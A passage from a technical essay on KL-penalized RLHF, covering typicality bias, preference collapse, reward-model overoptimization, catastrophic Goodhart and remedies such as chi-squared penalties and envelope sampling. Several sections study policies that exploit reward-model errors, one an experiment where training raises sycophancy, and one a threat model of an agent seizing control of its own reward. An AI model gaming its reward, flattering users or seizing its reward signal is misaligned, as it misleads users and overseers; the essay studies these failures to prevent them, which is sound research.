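$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi),$$

and the only part of the penalty that depends on the policy is $\beta\sum_x\pi_0(x)\log\pi(x)$. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(x)$ to zero, gives

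$$r(x)+\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(x)}{\pi(x)}-\lambda=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(x)}{\lambda-r(x)}.$$

Every probability must be positive, so $\lambda$ has to exceed the highest reward. The probabilities add up to more than one when $\lambda$ is just above that reward, and their sum falls steadily toward zero as $\lambda$ grows. Exactly one value of $\lambda$ therefore makes them add up to one.

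Two replies with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their prior ratio here too. For unequal rewards, the exponential has given way to a fraction that grows very large only near the top reward. A given $\beta$ has a different strength in the two objectives, so a fair comparison uses policies with the same average reward, here 1.03:

| Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
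| Reverse KL, $\beta\approx0.46$ | 0.127 | 0.550 | 0.165 | 0.158 |
| Forward KL, $\beta=1$ | 0.295 | 0.291 | 0.087 | 0.326 |

The forward optimum is slightly more spread out overall, but it gives the two good replies a combined 38% instead of 71%. The rest goes to the poor reply and the overrated one.

The belief has some basis. As $\beta$ falls, a low-reward reply's probability falls only in proportion to $\beta$, so at $\beta=0.1$ A still has 3%, compared with one in eight million under the reverse penalty. But D has 93%, which leaves only 7% for all the other replies, including any good ones.

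The forward penalty also differs in that it is zero for a reply with zero prior probability. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum may give such a reply some probability if its reward is higher than that of any reply the reference model can produce. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, training with this objective is not equivalent to minimizing a forward KL to any fixed target.

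*The Choice of Divergence* argues, in contrast, that a well-chosen divergence keeps a model's range of solutions broad. It reports gains on mathematics and database queries, both for single attempts and for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. With right-or-wrong rewards, the forward and reverse penalties both preserve the prior ratios among right answers, so at the optimum neither gives more variety than the other at the same success rate. But they can differ in how much they help with hard problems, which could explain the gains. For a prior success rate of 0.1% and $\beta=0.2$, the formulas give an optimal success rate of only 13% under the reverse penalty and 80% under the forward penalty. A forward penalty may also help during training, since it strongly discourages the policy from dropping replies.

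### Raters who favor familiar text

So far the reference model's preferences have entered the optimum once, through the prior. They can enter a second time through the reward if human raters like text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily read text as truer. They model the reward as

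$$r(x)=r_{\text{true}}(x)+\alpha\log\pi_0(x),$$

plus a noise term, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the tilted optimum gives

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

In Bayesian terms, the calculation counts the prior twice, because the evidence already includes it. Tilting therefore no longer preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good replies. With $\alpha=0.57$, the ratio of B's probability to C's grows from 3.3 to about 13 at $\beta=0.5$ and to about 3,200 at $\beta=0.1$.

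The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of replies that answer the same prompt and have the same correctness rating, and finds that raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the reply that was more likely under a pretrained model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence for its size. Equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable, so part of $\alpha$ could reflect real quality. The fit also used log-likelihoods per token, while the formula for $\gamma$ uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If "per token" means an average over the reply, $\alpha$ must be divided by the reply's length in that formula. For replies of 200 tokens at $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ would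 then be about 1.03 instead of 6.7.

Better reward modeling does not remove typicality bias, because an accurate reward model will reproduce the raters' preference for typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that the effect persists as preference data grows. Its supervised fine-tuning experiments also show that narrowing isn't inevitable, since some models were more varied than the human data before this training, which brought them closer to it.

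Zhang and colleagues remedy this by changing the prompt to ask for several replies along with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. In creative writing, this made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. Much of the variety therefore seems to survive training, even if a direct request does not bring it out. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same gap. On prompts that called for an even choice among options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and in some cases the favored option was over a million times as likely as an alternative. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning in general, so the result isn't specific evidence about the KL penalty.

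### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the prior even when the reward records human preferences perfectly. They want the policy's probabilities to match the share of people who prefer each reply. Under the standard model of human choices, the odds that people prefer $x$ to $y$ are $e^{r(x)-r(y)}$. The tilted optimum reproduces these odds only if $\beta=1$ and the reference model assigns the two replies equal probability. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and the reference model assigns 79% to "apples" and 21% to "oranges", the optimum at $\beta=1$ assigns about 90% to "apples".

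A smaller $\beta$ also exaggerates majorities. If the reference model gives two options equal probability, a preference of 51% to 49% becomes 60% to 40% at $\beta=0.1$ and 98% to 2% at $\beta=0.01$. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the minority view practically vanishes because the reference model gave it almost no probability. They show that replacing the KL penalty with other divergences in the same broad family does not remove the bias.

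They sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see whether such lopsided priors occur. The reference model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since a reply's probability shrinks with every added token. That explanation weakens the link to minority opinions, because a long reply can be far less likely than a short one that expresses the same view, and an opinion's share is the total probability of all replies that express it.

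Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of strength 1, which removes the prior and makes each reply's probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. Applying this to every reply fails for language, because meaningless strings are so numerous that they would take most of the probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy bonus only for replies that are likely enough under the reference model and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

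On Llama-2-7B at $\beta=1$, this reduced the policy's mismatch with the reward model's preferences, measured as a KL divergence over pairs of replies, from 2.23 to 1.57. But average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and the outputs became less varied as measured by the reported entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

### Choosing a different target

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that the framework permits as much variety as a developer wants. Suppose the desired policy is some distribution $q$ that gives positive probability to the same replies as the reference model. Solving the tilted optimum for the reward gives

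$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{q(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

and training to the optimum with this reward produces exactly $q$. A narrow optimum is therefore a consequence of the particular rewards and $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues accept this, and MARA is an application of it. The difficulty is knowing which $q$ to ask for.

The simplest adjustment is to increase $\beta$, which shrinks the effect of small reward differences and weakens typicality bias. Assuming $\alpha=0.57$ is accurate, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers $\gamma$ from 6.7 to 1.57. But a larger $\beta$ also makes bad replies more likely (A still has a probability of 35% at $\beta=1$), and it doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded replies. Changing the reward is more precise. A developer with a reliable estimate of $\alpha$ could subtract $\alpha\log\pi_0(x)$ from the reward so that the prior counts only once, or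 could treat reward differences smaller than the raters' disagreement as ties.

Developers can also reward variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys some methods that keep rare but good replies when selecting training data, and others that add rewards for novelty and surprise. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested a diversity reward on a task where Qwen3-1.7B had to find paths through a graph. Several valid routes passed through different groups of concepts, such as birds or fruits. GRPO sampled four attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned extra reward based on the fraction of the other three that shared no concepts with it. Ordinary GRPO explored relatively few groups even with a KL penalty, and the extra reward increased the number considerably. Because this kind of reward depends on what else the policy produces, it is not a fixed $r(x)$, and the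 formula for the tilted optimum does not give the solution directly.

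## Reward hacking as an update on flawed evidence

Even a varied policy produces good replies only if the reward tracks quality. In the four-reply example, suppose B and C have a true quality of 1 and A and D have a true quality of 0, so the reward model scores every reply correctly except D. The table shows the tilted optimum as the penalty weakens. The last column shows the quality that the same penalty would produce if D's reward were corrected to 0.

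| $\beta$ | Average reward | Average quality | Average quality with D corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ (reference model) | 0.410 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.565 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 1.998 | 0.002 | 0.9999 |

The average reward rises from each row to the next. Average quality peaks at about 0.72, where $\beta\approx0.49$ and the KL is 0.61, and then falls almost to zero. A developer who looks only at the reward would miss this decline.

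### A correct update on a wrong score

The last two columns come from the same formula, so the update itself isn't at fault. At $\beta=0.1$, each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by about 22,000. That would be reasonable if the scores were almost certainly right. D's high score is an error, but the update gives it the same weight as real evidence, which is enough to overcome a prior probability of 1%.

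*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that we can condition a language model, treated as a predictor, on observations but not directly on facts, and it counts reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way of conditioning. In the paper's example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. Conditioning on the camera showing a diamond makes it more likely that the diamond is there, but also that a thief has taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. A reward is likewise an observation, so conditioning on a high score favors every reply that gets one, including those that get it through a scoring error.

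We can also work out when quality will start to fall. The earlier rule for how each reply's probability changes with $1/\beta$ implies that the average of the true quality $q$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r,q).$$

Quality improves as long as reward and quality are positively correlated among the current policy's replies. In the example, their correlation is 0.92 under the reference model and −0.91 at $\beta=0.25$. A developer who tested this reward model on the reference model's replies would conclude that it was excellent.

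### Measuring the curve in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of replies, it labeled the higher-scoring reply as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

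They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward fitted the curves

$$R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a'-b'd).$$

The constants $a$ and $a'$ describe the initial improvement, and $b$ and $b'$ describe how quickly exploitation of the proxy's errors overtakes it. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it held up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't hold for very small KL. Its gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where the derivative is zero, and disappears at $e$ times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times as large. For best-of-$n$, the gain disappears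 at four times the KL of the peak.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's. Gao and colleagues suggested that the Bayesian account might explain this, since a larger policy may be a more accurate prior over what human demonstrators write.

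At a given KL, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score than unpenalized runs, but their gold score was no better. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

The finding is consistent with the exact solution. The tilted optimum has the highest *measured* reward possible for a given KL, but the derivation doesn't involve true quality. In the four-reply example, the best $\beta$ gives a quality of 0.72, while correcting D's score gives 0.97 at $\beta=0.25$.

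### Why random noise isn't enough

Errors in the reward don't always make quality fall. Suppose the measured reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is an error independent of $V$. The weight then splits into two factors,

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta},$$

and the second has no effect on the distribution of $V$. If the necessary averages are finite, quality ends up exactly where it would have been without the error. For normal distributions, average quality rises by $\sigma_V^2/\beta$, and the error adds $\sigma_X^2/(2\beta^2)$ to the KL without improving anything. Noise of this kind makes the measured reward overstate the gain, but more optimization still helps.

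A decline must therefore have another cause, such as errors that vary with the kind of reply. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to how the proxy behaves on replies unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. D is an example of this kind of error, since the reward model has seen few replies like it.

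### Later measurements

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, and $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ serves as an implicit reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimize too. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as their curve, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in quality. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

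Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, which the earlier work had not done. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 replies and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$. This approximates the tilted optimum directly, so failures of gradient training can't affect the result.

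The peak gain in gold reward grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, up to a constant, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with best-of-$n$ sampling, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, barely more than $\log M$ (99.0%) but far more than $\sqrt{M}$ (80.3%). For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

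A simple selection problem explains the slow growth. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, and the best of $2M$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. The earlier limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ also applies, so the smaller of the two bounds the gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to $\log M$. Their theory predicts no benefit from KL beyond this budget, but it doesn't quantify the harm. They have not yet tested the result with human preferences or a trained policy.

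### Heavy-tailed errors

The argument about independent noise assumed finite averages. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when that assumption fails. A reward has heavy tails if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$. For every $t$, $Z$ is at least $e^{t/\beta}$ times that probability, so with heavy tails $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$. The tilted optimum therefore does not exist, and the objective $J$ has no maximum.

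Kwa and colleagues prove this by constructing policies that exploit the tail. Choose a high threshold $t$, raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, and leave the relative probabilities on each side unchanged. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, while the KL is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}.$$

Under heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. For example, suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t\ge1$:

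| Threshold $t$ | Probability of exceeding $t$, reference model | Same, new policy | Gain in average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 |

If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a KL of 150. In the last row, 99.9% of replies come from essentially the same distribution as before. So if the extreme scores are errors and true quality has light tails, average quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

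Light tails give the opposite result if the error is independent of quality. The split into two factors then holds, and average quality rises without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided quality has no upper bound and $Z$ stays finite for every $\beta$. $Z$ stays finite only if the tails are lighter than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution are. The looser definition of light tails used by Kwa and colleagues includes exponential tails, for which $Z$ becomes infinite once $\beta$ is small enough.

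A length limit strictly rules out heavy-tailed rewards, because a highest reward then exists. The theorem still matters in practice if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. Even then, low-KL hacking is only one way to score highly, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL. Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case but can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care about very large losses. Bounds also don't prevent ordinary reward hacking, which occurs in the four-reply example with rewards between 0 and 2.

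The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. Scores from Starling 7B, an open reward model, were approximately normal on 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model, though its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL of 13.35. These results are reassuring for the models tested, but a stronger search might find higher scores.

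If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. Even an error that averages zero at every quality level can stop quality from improving. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from replies in that range. Under strong selection, average quality should approach 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because selection still favors the best replies within the range. In either case, quality stops improving while the measured reward keeps rising.

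### When the prior is an uncertain imitator

The prior can also be flawed. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that imitates a trusted demonstrator, such as a careful person. A small KL divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the person, which is what developers want. If the person would never write response D but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, a policy that always writes D has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator but an infinite one from the person.

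A good imitator will give some probability to things the person would never do, because it can't be sure how the person would act in new situations. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with an idealized imitator that considers every computer program as a possible description of the demonstrator. Each program gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. Their argument has four steps:

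1. Take any program that fits the demonstrator's past behavior, and add an instruction to pursue maximum reward once some event has happened for the first time.
2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the added instruction is short. Call its length $\Delta$ bits.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can favor the original. The modified programs keep at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
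4. After the event, a policy that pursues maximum reward therefore has a KL of at most $\Delta\log2$ from the imitator.

This limit covers everything the policy does afterward. If the instruction takes 1,000 bits, the total KL is at most 693 nats, whether the behavior lasts a hundred steps or a million. The limit doesn't depend on how cautious the demonstrator actually is.

More training data helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, so the policy needs a new one, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

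The prior mixes what the demonstrator does with the imitator's uncertainty about the demonstrator, and conditioning on high reward can exploit that uncertainty. The conclusion that this is dangerous also depends on near-maximal reward being harmful, as it would be if an agent could get it only by taking control of its own reward. The imitator is an idealization too, since no real network considers every program. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for diverging from the open model Mixtral. They found that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviors and that training exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment didn't test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple.

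The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain instead of spreading probability over the possibilities. In theory this avoids the problem, but computing it exactly is intractable, and nobody can yet test the proposal on a real system.

### A stronger penalty on rare replies

Because the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_0$, making a very rare reply common costs little. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

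$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]-1.$$

A policy that always gives D has a KL of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. If D's prior probability were one in a million, these would be 13.8 and 999,999.

This divergence also limits how much errors can inflate the reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can rise by at most $\sigma_X\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\sigma_X$ is the error's standard deviation under the reference model. The limit holds even for heavy-tailed errors if their variance is finite, as it is in the example with tail probability $t^{-3}$.

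Replacing KL with chi-squared in the objective changes the optimum from an exponential to a straight line,

$$\pi(x)=\pi_0(x)\,\frac{\max(r(x)-\lambda,\,0)}{2\beta},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-reply example, setting $\beta=0.205$ gives an average reward of 1.05 and an average quality of 0.95, with D at 5%. The KL-regularized policy with the same average reward has a quality of 0.71, with D at 17%. The protection is still limited, because the chi-squared policy also always gives D once $\beta$ falls to 0.005.

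Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They combine the KL and chi-squared penalties by replacing DPO's $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ with $\pi/\pi_0+\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, a one-line change in code. The KL penalty keeps every reply's probability above zero, whereas the chi-squared penalty alone can give low-reward replies zero probability, as it does with A in the example.

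The main result guarantees that the new method can compete with a good policy if it has enough comparisons to cover the replies that policy gives. Methods that rely on KL alone can need data covering every policy that training might consider, including bad ones. The guarantee assumes the standard model of human choices.

The disadvantage of a chi-squared penalty is that it limits rare successes as much as rare mistakes. With right-or-wrong rewards and $\beta=0.2$, the chi-squared optimum raises a success rate of 0.1% only to 0.35%, compared with 13% under the KL penalty. A smaller $\beta$ would allow more improvement but also more exploitation of errors. The chi-squared penalty therefore seems a poor choice when a reliable checker supplies the reward and the aim is to solve problems the reference model rarely solves.

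For agents that act over many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on which distributions it compares. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective and proposed penalizing changes in which states the agent visits. A KL penalty on states is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors. A chi-squared penalty on states would limit the error in the same way as it does for replies.

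### Allowing for uncertainty in the reward

Both penalties treat all rare replies alike. A more selective approach, called pessimism, lowers the reward only where the reward model is unsure. Suppose the uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, is 1.5 for D and 0.1 for the other replies. Subtracting one standard deviation from each reward leaves D with 0.5 and B and C with 0.9. At $\beta=0.25$, this raises average quality from 0.41 to 0.97.

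The effect of the uncertainty depends on how it enters the formula. Averaging the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ over the possible rewards would increase D's weight, just as naive conditioning favored a gamble with a rare large payoff. If D's reward were normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, this averaging at $\beta=0.25$ would give D the same weight as a certain reward of 6.5.

The uncertainty is hard to measure. One method trains several reward models and uses their disagreement to estimate it. This fails when the models all share an error, for example because they were trained on data with the same flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Huang and colleagues think the difficulty of measuring uncertainty efficiently may be the greatest obstacle to using pessimism in language models. They chose the chi-squared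 penalty partly because it doesn't need a separate uncertainty estimate.

### Collecting better evidence

The most direct remedy for wrong evidence is to correct it. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which replies experts should label when they can label only a few. Experts usually label a sample from the current model, which will probably miss rare errors. In the four-reply example, eight replies sampled from the reference model have an 8% chance of including D, while eight from the policy trained to $\beta=0.25$ have a 99.9% chance, because training has already made the error common.

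Their method, envelope sampling, builds on this. They start from the policy that training on the uncorrected reward would produce, then shift some probability toward its rarer replies, since a corrected reward might favor those instead. Experts label replies from this new distribution, the developer corrects the reward, and the final training begins. If $\rho$ is the distribution of labeled replies, $h$ the true reward and $r$ the corrected one, the shortfall in the true objective is at most

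$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C(\rho)\;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r).$$

The factor $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio of a reply's probability under any plausible trained policy to its probability under $\rho$. Envelope sampling minimizes this factor.

In their clinical experiment, a small model wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model scored how complete the notes were. The scorer overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model revised the scoring instructions after seeing eight labeled notes, and training followed:

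| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labeling ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labeling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality was only 0.007 higher than the untrained model's. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated the quality because physicians could not review thousands of notes.

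A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The original model answered wrongly 3.1% of the time, and tilting it toward a judge that valued agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary samples, the error rate was still above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%. Finding every relevant answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model. The test was favorable because each question had only two possible answers and each label completely corrected the reward for the labeled answer.

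The method requires an extra round of optimization against the flawed reward before the real training starts. Sampling can also take a lot of compute, because the simplest procedure rejects many candidates when the assumed errors are large compared with $\beta$. The method's guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within a chosen distance of the flawed one, which developers usually can't verify.

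## Training methods that match a target distribution

Training with a KL penalty pulls the policy toward a target distribution, the tilted optimum, which developers set only indirectly through the reward and $\beta$. In another family of methods, the developer specifies the target distribution $q$ directly, chooses a divergence to measure how far the model is from it, and picks an algorithm that reduces that divergence.

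When the network can't represent the target distribution exactly, different divergences can favor different policies, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. Some divergences may also be easier to minimize with gradient training.

In a small example from Kruszewski and colleagues, a model has three possible answers. The first and third are right, and the target gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows scores for three imperfect policies under divergences that range from forward KL toward reverse KL, where a lower score means a closer match to the target.

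| Policy | Forward KL | Halfway | Near reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 |
| Mostly the first (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| Nearly always the third (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 |

Forward KL favors the even spread, although that policy is wrong a third of the time. Near reverse KL, both policies that are right 90% of the time beat it, including the one that has almost dropped a right answer. (Forward KL here measures distance from the target, unlike the forward KL penalty discussed earlier, which measures distance from the reference model.)

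### Choosing averages instead of rewards

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) developed an early version of this approach, Generation with Distributional Control, in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. The developer chooses features $\phi_i(x)$ of a text, such as 1 if it mentions a woman and 0 if not, and sets the average that each feature should have:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\phi_i(x)] = m_i.$$

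These are called moment constraints. An average of 1 requires every text to have the feature, while an average of 0.5 requires half of them to have it. Many distributions can satisfy the same constraints, so the method picks the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$. When the constraints can be met without ruling any text out, it has the form

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\phi_i(x)\Big).$$

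Statisticians call this form an exponential family. It is also the tilted optimum for the reward $\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)$ at $\beta=1$. The developer chooses the average of each $\phi_i(x)$ and solves for the coefficients $\lambda_i$ that produce those averages, whereas in ordinary KL-regularized training the averages follow from a reward chosen in advance.

Khalifa and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 that wrote short biographies, only 7.4% of which were about women. To reach 50%, the odds that a biography is about a woman must rise from $0.074/0.926$ to 1, so the target multiplies the weight of every such biography by about 12.5, which gives $\lambda=\log 12.5\approx2.53$.

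This shortcut doesn't work with several overlapping features. Instead, the algorithm draws a batch of texts from the reference model and gives each text $x$ an importance weight of $\exp(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x))$, so that weighted averages over the batch estimate averages under the target distribution. It then adjusts the coefficients $\lambda_i$ until the weighted average of each feature $\phi_i$ matches its desired value.

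Knowing the formula for $q$ doesn't give us a model that can write text from it one token at a time. The second stage therefore trains a policy to minimize the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, by following

$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{\mu(x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the model that supplies the samples, which is the reference model at first. Whenever the policy's estimated KL from the target falls below that of $\mu$, the policy becomes the new $\mu$. Updating $\mu$ matters when the target requires a rare feature. In one experiment, every text had to contain "Wikileaks", which appeared in only about 8 of every 100,000 texts from GPT-2, so nearly all the early samples had a weight of zero.

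The trained policies moved toward their targets but often fell well short. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, against a target of 50%. In a run with four constraints on professions, science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 32%, both with a target of 40%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%, both with a target of 10%.

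Korbak argues in his thesis that distribution matching is strictly more general than RLHF, which is a special case of it. In principle, the difference is small, because a suitable reward can make almost any distribution the optimum of KL-regularized RL, including one in which half the biographies are about women. But distribution matching lets a developer specify that target directly, whereas encoding it in a reward requires the right $\lambda$, which depends on the reference model's output distribution and isn't known in advance.

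### Matching is not maximizing

If the current policy supplies the samples, the forward-KL update weights each reply by $q(x)/\pi(x)$. It then looks just like a policy gradient with $q(x)/\pi(x)$ as the reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, explain why it isn't one. This "reward" changes with the policy, and its average is

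$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{\pi(x)} = 1$$

for every policy that covers the target, so there is nothing to maximize. The KL-penalized reward $r(x)-\beta\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ also changes with the policy, but the extra gradient term this creates averages to zero. KL-regularized reinforcement learning is therefore both reward maximization and distribution matching.

Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to maximize the target's weight instead of matching the target distribution. They used ordinary reinforcement learning with $Z\,q(x)$ as the reward, and the goal was very positive text. All 10,000 samples from the resulting model were the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism. When they trained with a KL penalty, in the style of Ziegler and colleagues, two sentences made up about 80% of the samples. The examples listed for distributional control each appeared once. Across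 17 such tasks, the KL-penalized method met the constraints slightly more often than distributional control, but its output was less varied and its training less stable.

Korbak and colleagues also borrowed a baseline from reinforcement learning, which makes the gradient estimates vary less without changing their average. They subtracted a constant, 1 in this notation, from the weight. A reply then gains probability if the policy produces it less often than the target does, and loses probability if the policy produces it more often. In their experiments, the baseline made training more stable with small batches and helped the models satisfy more of the constraints.

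For a policy with one logit $z_i$ per reply, the exact update is

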